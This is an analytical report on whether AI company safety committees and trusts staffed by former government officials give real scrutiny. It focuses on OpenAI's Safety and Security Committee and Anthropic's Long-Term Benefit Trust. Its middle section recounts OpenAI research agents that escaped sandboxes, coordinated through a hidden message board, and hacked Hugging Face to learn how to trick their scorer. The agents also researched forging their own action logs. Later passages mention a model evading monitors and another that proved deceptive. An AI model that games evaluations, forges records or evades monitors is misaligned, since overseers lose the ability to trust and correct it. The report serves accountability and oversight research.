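# Credibility of AI lab safety reviews led by former government officials

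## Who reviews safety inside AI companies, and where former officials come in

Companies that build advanced AI systems examine them for danger before and after release. Their staff test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it behaves as intended, and whether thieves could steal it. Someone then has to judge the results and decide what to do. In this report, a safety review is any examination of a company's models or safety practices that the company sets up or pays for. The reviewers may be directors, employees, advisers or hired outsiders.

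Since 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have given several of these places to former officials, meaning people who held a government post before they joined the review. They include a general who ran the National Security Agency (NSA), a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a scientist who tested AI models for the US government. Such people may catch faults that the company missed, or make known faults harder to ignore. They may also do little more than make the company look well supervised. The same doubt is older in banking, medicine and transport, where it is usually discussed as the revolving door, the movement of people between government bodies and the companies those bodies oversee.

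### What a review decides

Safety reviews lead to decisions about whether to release a model or hold it back for more work, which safeguards to attach to it, and what to tell the public after something goes wrong.

Anthropic makes the first three under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it wrote itself. Under the 2026 text, the company's own experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months on the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. Colleagues look for weak points in the draft, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The draft then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment or further development goes ahead. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects part of the board, receive the report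 after that decision. However, the board and the Trust must both approve the report beforehand if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's model adds little risk because rivals' models already pose much of it.

At OpenAI, directors can overrule the executives on a release. When OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 it had four members, was led by a university professor, and could halt releases it found unsafe.

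After an incident, a company can let an outside technical organisation examine its models or records and report what happened. The research nonprofit METR published the first independent findings on an incident in which OpenAI's systems hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in August 2026, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026).

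### Why the companies' own reviews carry weight

Nobody in the US government makes these decisions for the companies. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an executive order that only asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review, so they are free to keep a model from federal testers.

The government office that tests AI systems has few testers. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under the Trump administration. It then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) around the time of a September order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced the term "artificial intelligence". According to an Associated Press investigation published in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026),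 the office is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after roughly three months, and the head of the parent institute has also served as acting director since then. The office has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August.

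CAISSI's independence is also in dispute. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Trump has asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and ABC News noted that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. A committee or trust inside the company can therefore be the last body able to stop a release, and the public learns its reasoning mostly from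 the company.

### The seats and their powers

Membership of a board committee is the most powerful safety review position that a former official has held so far. Members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company. The committee can stop a release, but a member acting alone can only argue and vote. OpenAI's announcements of the committee and its former officials don't include pay terms.

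Anthropic's trustees sit a level higher and further from the models. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and the trustees have since elected their own successors to one-year terms, in consultation with the company. They hold no equity and are paid only for their time. Their main power is to elect and remove directors. Since April 2026, the Trust has also had the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, according to the public page where Anthropic logs every change to the policy (Anthropic, 2023).

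It is unclear how much control the Trust gains from its right to elect a majority of the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) read the company's charter and counted four Trust seats out of seven, one of them vacant in October. That left three directors on each side, with the chief executive holding the tie-breaking vote. Large enough supermajorities of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the trust agreement was not public when loops wrote. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned share sale, the Trust keeps its right to elect a majority of directors, and a company owned by the founders gets 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters.

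Senior staff see more of the raw evidence than any director or trustee. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases jointly with the chief executive, and a head of security or model testing can influence what information reaches the board. But they are salaried employees, and their careers depend on the executives whose plans they may need to block.

Advisers have the least independence, because the company picks them, pays them and decides when to consult them. In 2024 OpenAI said it would "retain and consult with" outside experts to support its new safety committee, and named two former officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. TechCrunch, quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024), pointed out that OpenAI did not disclose the group's size or makeup, or the limits of its influence.

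A company's board usually appoints the leader of a one-off inquiry, at the company's expense. The inquiry's credibility depends on its terms of reference, the written rules on scope, powers, access, pay, staff and the right to publish. A leader who is free to publish can embarrass the company badly, while one who reports privately to the board can find just as much without outsiders learning any of it.

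Hired auditors similarly depend on their contract. Under Anthropic's written policy, the company selects reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the policy discourages choosing teams whose income comes entirely from Anthropic and similar firms. Reviewers receive the Risk Report with minimal redactions, and Anthropic asks them for public comments within 30 days. They may criticise the report or the company's conduct as long as they leave out confidential information, but they cannot halt anything the company does. Anthropic must get a full outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model above the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. Some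 want audits to become the norm. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reported that Miles Brundage had founded AVERI to press for independent audits of the top labs.

### What different officials bring

Ex-regulators who review a company in an industry they once supervised or tested know its rules and the usual ways around them. AI has very few such people because federal testing is small and voluntary. The closest equivalent is a technical tester such as Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later evaluated advanced models for the US AI Safety Institute and then for CAISI. Testers like him know how an evaluation can mislead, and other AI researchers are the most inclined to trust them as reviewers.

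Former intelligence and military officers know how hostile states steal secrets. This knowledge is directly relevant to protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, and it reassures defence agencies and corporate customers. It is not enough alone to judge whether a model is deceiving its testers. Former politicians and White House aides know how governments make decisions and whom to call. The general public is most likely to recognise their names, though supporters of the other party may hold their involvement against the company.

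Judges and central bankers fit none of these groups well. They bring experience in weighing evidence and a reputation for impartiality. Ben Bernanke would count as an ex-regulator on a bank's board because he oversaw banks as chair of the Federal Reserve, but on Anthropic's Trust he is an eminent economist with experience of a financial crisis.

### Telling scrutiny from borrowed trust

Here, scrutiny means review that can find faults the company missed or hid, and can change what the company does or what outsiders know. The reviewer has written authority to delay a release or to publish, sees the evidence unredacted, and has the skill or staff to check it. Scrutiny should later produce identifiable results, such as a postponed model, an extra safeguard, or a published disagreement.

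A reviewer lends legitimacy when their name raises outsiders' trust in the company without a matching improvement in safety or in the information outsiders receive. The signs are missing terms of reference, a long silence after the announcement, and an announcement that dwells on the reviewer's distinguished career but doesn't explain their powers. Timing close to a scandal or a share sale is a weaker sign, since companies also have honest reasons to strengthen oversight then. Silence is also ambiguous, because a committee may have delayed a model's release without telling anyone.

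Most real appointments show both sets of signs. OpenAI (2024) presented retired general Paul Nakasone's appointment to its board and the SSC as a reflection of its "commitment to safety and security" and cited his military record. It also tied his seat to protecting its training computers and model weights, work that he plainly understands. Bernanke joined the Trust in July 2026, a month after Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft for its share sale. The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) described him as "a central-bank-grade name". Anthropic singled out his contribution to its economic research, which is not closely related to testing models for danger, but he now also has a say in who governs the company.

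Christiano's appointment in September 2026 is the hardest to classify. The OpenAI Foundation praised him as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate", using his independence to support its own credibility. But he had also said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on a path to an acceptable level of risk, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, so the company was probably not looking only for a friendly reviewer. He is only partly a *former* official, because he remains a senior technical adviser at the government's testing centre. To avoid a conflict of interest, he recuses himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His appointment gives OpenAI's committee an experienced tester but leaves the centre, which has few to spare, unable to use him for testing.

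### The appointments so far

The table lists the main appointments of former officials to oversight or advisory seats at OpenAI and Anthropic. It doesn't cover Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI, which may have made similar appointments. Most dates and roles come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own announcements. The date for Chris Liddell's appointment to Anthropic's board comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). Anthropic announced that Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the date comes from Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Joyce's and Carlin's former government posts come from Carrier Management (2024).

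| Person | Government past | Role and date | Kind of role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob Joyce | NSA cybersecurity director | OpenAI security adviser, available to the SSC, May 2024 | Advises |
| John Carlin | Justice Department official | Outside expert for the SSC, May 2024 | Advises |
| Paul Nakasone | Head of the NSA and US Cyber Command | OpenAI board and SSC, June 2024 | Sits on the review |
| Richard Fontaine | State Department and National Security Council | Anthropic's Trust, June 2025 | Sits on the Trust |
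| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | California Supreme Court justice | Anthropic's Trust, January 2026; chief global affairs officer, August 2026 | Sat on the Trust, then policy work |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff | Anthropic's board, February 2026 | Sits on the board |
| Ben Bernanke | Federal Reserve chair | Anthropic's Trust, July 2026 | Sits on the Trust |
| Paul Christiano | Model evaluator at the US AI Safety Institute and CAISI | OpenAI Foundation board and SSC, non-voting observer on the company's board, September 2026 | Sits on the review |

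Former officials sometimes get board seats for reasons other than their government experience. Liddell had also been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and had helped take General Motors public, which is useful experience for a company about to sell shares.

None of the eight leads the body in question. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the SSC. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the Trust. No one-off safety review led by a former official was found at any AI company either, though a private one may exist because companies have no general duty to announce such inquiries. Without a known example, any claim about how well former officials *lead* AI safety reviews has to rely on evidence from other industries.

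Trustees can easily move from oversight to policy work. Cuéllar joined the Trust in January 2026 and left in August to run Anthropic's policy and government relations. The ban on equity for trustees did not prevent that move. Any trustee who hopes for an executive job has a reason to stay on good terms with management, though there is no sign that this influenced Cuéllar.

Other well-known former officials never had an oversight seat. Financial News listed Dean Ball and Chris Lehane among OpenAI's recruits. Ball is a former White House adviser who helped draft Trump's AI plan, and Lehane advised President Bill Clinton. Financial News also listed Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister, as an adviser to Anthropic, and reported the criticism that companies make such hires to influence regulation.

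The widest count of former officials in the AI industry comes from the Revolving Door Project, an American watchdog group. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), updated on August 3, counts 98 former senior staff of the Biden administration. The group used targeted searches and checked the results against professional biographies and government records. It defines the industry broadly, including chipmakers, defence contractors, lobby groups, consultancies and venture capital firms as well as model developers. The count covers only the Biden administration, so it excludes Liddell and Ball. Nine days later, the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total at over 100, with 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, 9 at Meta and more than half at other organisations.

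The group campaigns for a future Democratic administration to keep these people out of high office, above all in AI policy and procurement, and it sees their hiring as a bid for lax rules and government contracts. Its examples support a narrower claim, that few of these former officials work on safety. Katrina Mulligan, a former senior Pentagon official, heads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government, and Joel Meyer, formerly of Homeland Security, runs Anthropic's work for federal civilian agencies. Steven Schram, a former State Department official who manages Meta's Child Safety Project, is one of the few whose job concerns safety.

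## What is known from the AI companies themselves

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has left the fullest public record of any AI company safety review that includes former government officials. Its chair has described its work under oath. The committee was also overseeing safety at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company's models broke into another company's servers, so one can ask what the committee knew and did. The evidence from other AI companies is mostly announcements and written policies.

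### From advisory group to veto

When OpenAI's board created its safety committee in May 2024, most of the members were company staff. OpenAI named four directors to lead it, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. The other five members were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. The committee had 90 days to examine OpenAI's safety processes and recommend changes to the full board. Retired general Paul Nakasone joined in June. In August, OpenAI added Zico Kolter, a professor who studies how to make AI models safe and hard to manipulate (OpenAI, 2024).

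The group recommended, among other things, that a more independent body replace it. In September, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), Kolter became chair of a new oversight committee made up entirely of outside directors. Altman and the five employees left, while Nakasone stayed, along with Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had addressed any safety concerns. Company leaders would brief the committee on the tests of each major model, and it would receive technical reports and meet safety staff, so nearly all its information would still come from management.

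The committee's present powers date from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers from two advocacy groups, reviews these terms one by one. The campaign opposes the restructuring, which it considers a major loss for the public, but it cites the clause behind each point.

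Under the agreements, the SSC is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release. The company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security issues. According to an earlier update from Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general defined these issues to include every action and decision of the committee's members. The chair may sit only on the Foundation's board, but he can observe the company's board meetings.

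These powers are strong on paper, but several of the governing documents are secret. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval or the board resolution that sets out the committee's scope. The company must supply the Foundation with staff and resources under another unpublished agreement. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to help the Foundation oversee the company, although the Foundation has hired grantmaking staff. At a trial in May 2026, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean less than the campaigners think. Still, a committee of part-time directors without staff has to accept most technical claims without checking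 them.

The membership is also a problem. In early September 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The campaign counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. It included D'Angelo because Quora is a large OpenAI customer. It did not include Nakasone, which may reflect a modest advantage of recruiting from government, since a career officer brings fewer ties to customers and suppliers than a technology executive does.

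### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in the same trial, Musk v. Altman, in which Elon Musk challenged OpenAI's turn away from its nonprofit origins. Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also held models up on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company.

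Kolter had reasons to make the committee look good, because he chairs it and OpenAI needed to show that its charity was really in control. But he was speaking under oath about events that would have left internal records, so he is unlikely to have invented the delays. Even Not For Private Gain, which doubts that OpenAI has kept several of its other commitments, marks it as compliant on this one.

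It is hard to judge what the delays meant because OpenAI has not disclosed which models they affected, when they happened, how long they lasted or what worried the committee. The committee might have asked for more time because the staff's tests were running late, as any competent manager would. Or it might have decided that finished tests were inadequate when the staff thought they were sufficient. Only the second would show the committee finding something the company had missed. The lack of pushback is just as hard to interpret. Executives may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for things they were willing to give.

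The informal delays may be the more useful part of the testimony. A request for more data avoids a confrontation and gives staff a reason to have the data ready next time, but members have to know what to ask for. Kolter knows this for most technical tests, and Nakasone presumably does for security, but nobody outside OpenAI knows who asked for what. Outsiders learned about the delays only later, because a rival sued.

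### A breach that no release decision could have stopped

The incident of July 2026 started in OpenAI's research systems. The company was training and testing AI agents, copies of a model that work through long tasks on their own. It kept each one in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. In May some agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and soon afterwards they found a way to reach the internet through it.

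OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Not For Private Gain noted that on June 27 other staff linked suspicious activity to a test of hacking skills but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents' heavy use crashed the software store on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the messages, and then restarted the hacking tests. The leaders handling the crash did not know the message board existed.

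By July 8 the agents had a new one. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face and took credentials and some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. An internal alarm went off on July 19, and a day later OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

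Little is known about the SSC's role. When OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility for the incident on July 21, it said the committee was overseeing its review and receiving regular briefings on the new security controls. A week later it promised to take the finished review to the committee and to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI staff. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its long August 26 post about what went wrong. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee heard about the warnings in May and June.

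The SSC's best-documented power, to hold back a release, was useless here because the model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, but it could have used that authority only if it knew something was wrong, and the early warnings had not reached even the people managing the July crash. Nakasone's NSA background probably made him better placed than any other director to recognise an intrusion in progress, but it could not help if nobody told him about this one.

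A committee can also look for problems itself. OpenAI was already monitoring the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works, in many of its training runs, but not in the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An auditor with a few staff and some time could have asked in the spring which tests ran without monitoring. It is unclear whether anyone on the committee did.

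### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI afterwards brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate its main findings, and asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine how the models had behaved. Three of the two groups' researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Their 91-page report came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page technical report.

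METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave the public a much better idea of the scale. About 1,200 agents had used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

METR and Redwood's investigation also changed the accepted explanation of the attack. It found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke in to get the solutions to their test, but the investigation found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the message board. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got each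 answer and would fail them for cheating. In August OpenAI gave much the same account, in a report that drew partly on the outside investigation.

The agents also did extensive research into forging, editing and deleting the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained forged steps, though all the forgeries they saw were small experiments. OpenAI left this out of its August post. Anyone who judges a model by reading records of its actions, whether a staff monitor or a board committee, depends on those records being genuine.

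OpenAI deserves some credit for allowing real scrutiny. It gave the investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth, so the investigators could explain in detail what the agents did. But OpenAI also set the inquiry's scope. It limited the period to June 26 to July 13, which excluded the beginnings in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards had been effective, whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were any good, and how its managers had acted.

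The team's access was also uneven. The original plan was a two-day visit to review about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team raised questions and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied a much larger set on the last visit. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, wrote that their picture of what had happened "shifted greatly" at that point. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan, the public would have received a less accurate account from the same respected reviewers.

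There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they handed most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI had blocked access to the main model in the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either.

Every paid or invited reviewer faces some version of the publication terms that applied to METR and Redwood. They were free to describe the scope and terms of their work in outline, but OpenAI could remove anything else that was not already public. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning in the published version, while the private version had more than a hundred. In return, the investigators stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had marked it. Readers can't check that statement, but the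 investigators have staked their reputations on it.

METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000, for the analysis. The investigators also faced a pressure unrelated to money. They wrote in a footnote that they knew a report like theirs might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their substantive conclusions. Reviewers rarely admit this so openly, and the admission makes the report easier to trust. It also shows that a reviewer who turns down payment still depends on the company for the next invitation.

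Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, objected that OpenAI chose both the investigators and what they saw. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details from its report. Rep. Casar told OpenAI, in a letter released by his office, that its answers to his questions were insufficient and that it had failed to release the logs he wanted.

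Three visitors who had six days told the public far more about the incident than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has, even though the committee has standing authority over the whole company. Unlike the visitors, the committee could order OpenAI to make changes, but OpenAI has not reported any such order.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Two weeks after the reports came out, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. His appointment seems to have met a legal requirement in the 2025 agreements, which gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who, like Kolter, would sit only on the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain had just complained that the company had not yet named one. Christiano appears to qualify because he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. In announcing his appointment, the OpenAI Foundation linked it only in general terms to its commitments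 to the attorneys general.

He is still an adviser at the US government's AI testing centre, and his recusal there keeps him from helping OpenAI through his government work. The Foundation did not announce a recusal from committee business involving the centre, or say what he should do if, for instance, the committee discussed giving the centre early access to a model. The rules on such double roles come later in this report.

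Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He asked people to judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, but stressed that these numbers were only a way of expressing his beliefs. Although he had disclaimed any endorsement, he added that he was encouraged to see the rest of the board and OpenAI's leaders taking the danger seriously.

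By November he sounded more alarmed. He said on a podcast that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His September estimate was worded differently, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. He wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because their security was too weak to prevent theft of the results. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. A week before the podcast, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he had called a takeover a high risk within three years.

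All this supports the view that Christiano is independent. Directors rarely say publicly that their own company should halt part of its core research, and criticism that may harm the speaker is easier to believe than praise. The doubts he expressed about the industry when he joined also support this view.

On a less flattering view, the Foundation gets credit for having a prominent critic on its board whether or not anyone there follows his advice. Christiano spoke on the podcast as a private citizen and said he was not reporting the board's views. He said a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he did not say where anyone stood. Since September, the public has learned a lot about Christiano's opinions but almost nothing about the committee's work. He could keep issuing warnings for years while the committee approved every model, and the arrangement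 would still look healthy to outsiders.

The first reading seems right about Christiano himself. That doesn't settle whether it is right about the committee, because by his own standard, speeches aren't evidence about a company. Because he is outspoken, people would notice if he resigned or suddenly went quiet, and OpenAI must know that. This gives him some leverage that a discreet director lacks, but only if he is willing to use it.

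### Who decided on Astra

In August and September 2026, OpenAI made several decisions about Astra, its next major model, that look like the results of an effective safety review. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. "Critical" is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for dangerous capabilities. The company said it would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security standards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, so the government had apparently not ordered the delay.

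OpenAI presented the slowdown as a routine application of its framework, comparing it with the steps it took in 2025 when its models approached a lower threshold for biology. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that the model did reach the critical level and that its safeguards were now sufficient for release. It also reported that a large training run paused earlier had restarted on August 28. OpenAI released the model on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra.

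OpenAI did not say who made the final judgement on Astra. It wrote "we" throughout its announcements and named no committee or executive. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Under the 2025 agreements, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a release. Presumably both groups looked at Astra, but the announcements don't confirm it.

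The release of Astra involved a hard trade-off. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI judged that the better behaviour and new protections outweighed the difficulty of monitoring it. A sceptical reviewer might have asked for more time, because the company had discovered six weeks earlier that its agents were secretly sharing hacking tips.

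Such a reviewer would also have had no written standard to apply. OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model reached a critical level, and the existing text contained no safeguards for that level. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI designated Astra critical without having made the update. The campaigners acknowledged that OpenAI had said in August that it would revise the framework, but objected that it was improvising protections at the moment it needed them. A committee in that position can still say no, but it has to rely on its own judgement, which a company can dispute more easily than a rule it wrote itself.

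Christiano had no vote on the release, since he joined the SSC about a week later. Nakasone was still a director at the time, and his knowledge of hacking was more relevant to this decision than to most.

On September 28 OpenAI cancelled the October release of an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributed the decision to concerns OpenAI's researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had performed poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), it was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to overstep its limits to finish a task.

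The cancellation was expensive for OpenAI, as it came a day before the company's annual developer event and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson gave OpenAI credit, but found it worrying that a private company should be making such a choice when there is money to be made from releasing the best model.

None of these accounts mentions the SSC, and there is no evidence that Christiano, who had been a member for less than three weeks, influenced the decision. The simplest explanation is that employees ran the tests, disliked the results and persuaded the executives. If so, OpenAI's internal process can stop a model without help from any former official. The committee would matter most if executives wanted to go ahead with a model that staff wanted to delay, and nobody outside OpenAI has seen how it would behave in that situation.

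### A small and selective record

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, described in the previous section, works mainly by electing and removing directors, so its influence on any particular model would be hard to see even if it were large. A change in February 2026 shows a weakness of all such bodies. Axios reported that Anthropic had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to withdraw its commitment to pause training powerful models if their abilities outpaced the company's means of controlling them. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while careless rivals continued.

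The argument is serious, but a reviewer who holds a company to its own policy can demand less whenever the company relaxes that policy. Axios did not report whether the trustees supported or opposed the change.

Anthropic also had security failures in 2026. In July it published an account of three incidents in which its models gained access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. Not For Private Gain considered OpenAI's incident more serious, partly because OpenAI's agents discovered and exploited previously unknown flaws, while Anthropic's incidents stemmed from an outside supplier's configuration mistakes. The campaigners did not say what part the Trust played.

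Nothing comparable to Kolter's testimony turned up for Anthropic's trustees or for whoever reviews safety at Google DeepMind. They could be intervening less often than OpenAI's committee, but it could equally be that nobody has yet called them to testify.

The way the OpenAI evidence became public also affects what it can prove. Kolter described the two delays because of a lawsuit, and the committee's powers are known largely because two attorneys general negotiated over them. Hugging Face reported the July attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. By contrast, OpenAI chose to announce the Astra slowdown, which made the company look careful. The public therefore sees the failures that OpenAI couldn't keep quiet and the successes it wanted to announce. The strongest evidence against a committee would be that it read a worrying report and approved the model anyway, but the public would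 normally not find out. It might not find out about a private objection that worked either. A success rate calculated from the known cases would therefore be unreliable.

The record still shows that a company's own committee, with a former general among its members, can obtain delays. It also shows that outsiders working on the company's terms can publish findings that the company left out of its main public account, and that a director with a government post can publicly contradict his company's direction and keep his seat for at least two months.

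This evidence can't show that former officials made the difference in any of these cases. Kolter, an academic, chaired the committee and gave the testimony, and the people who investigated the July attack came from research organisations. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose, in the first annual report required by the 2025 agreements, when the committee used its powers, what staff it has and how it learned of the year's incidents. Full answers would show whether the committee works, but finding out what Nakasone or Christiano adds to it would require the minutes.

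## When a paid reviewer's verdict carries information

Outsiders can't read the minutes of OpenAI's committee, so they must judge a review by its verdict, or by the release that follows it. Economists have long studied the same problem with salesmen, auditors and credit rating agencies. Many of their models rest on Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives. Under that rule, a favourable verdict is evidence that a company is sound only if an unsound company would be less likely to get one.

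### A worked example

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 60% chance (an illustrative figure) that an AI company's safety practices are sound. A reviewer then examines the company and passes it.

A strict reviewer passes a sound company 95% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time. Sound companies that pass make up 57% of all possible cases (0.6 × 0.95), and unsound companies that pass make up 12% (0.4 × 0.30). After a pass, the outsider's belief that the company is sound should be

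0.57 / (0.57 + 0.12) ≈ 0.83.

Now suppose the reviewer is captive, meaning they serve the company's interests. (Economists call this capture, as they do with regulators.) A captive reviewer also passes 95% of sound companies, but passes 90% of unsound ones. The 0.12 in the formula becomes 0.36, and belief after a pass is 0.61, almost the same as before the review.

An outsider who mistakes the captive reviewer for a strict one will be too confident by about 0.21. A company gains this extra confidence when a respected reviewer's name makes it seem more legitimate and nothing else changes.

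An honest reviewer can still be useless if they can't recognise a badly designed test, because they will pass sound and unsound companies at nearly the same rate. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls evidence "neutral" if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, so it should not change anyone's beliefs. An honest general's approval of a test for deception could be close to neutral, but outsiders could learn a great deal from the same general's approval of a computer network.

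Outsiders usually don't know which kind of reviewer they are dealing with. If they think strict and captive are equally likely, a pass should raise their belief to 0.70. In this example the strict reviewer refuses 31% of the time and the captive one 7%, so a single public refusal raises the chance that the reviewer is strict from 50% to 82%. Delays can likewise improve the committee's reputation only if people hear about them, so Zico Kolter's testimony about two formal delays is valuable if the committee really doubted the models.

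### Verdicts that stay private

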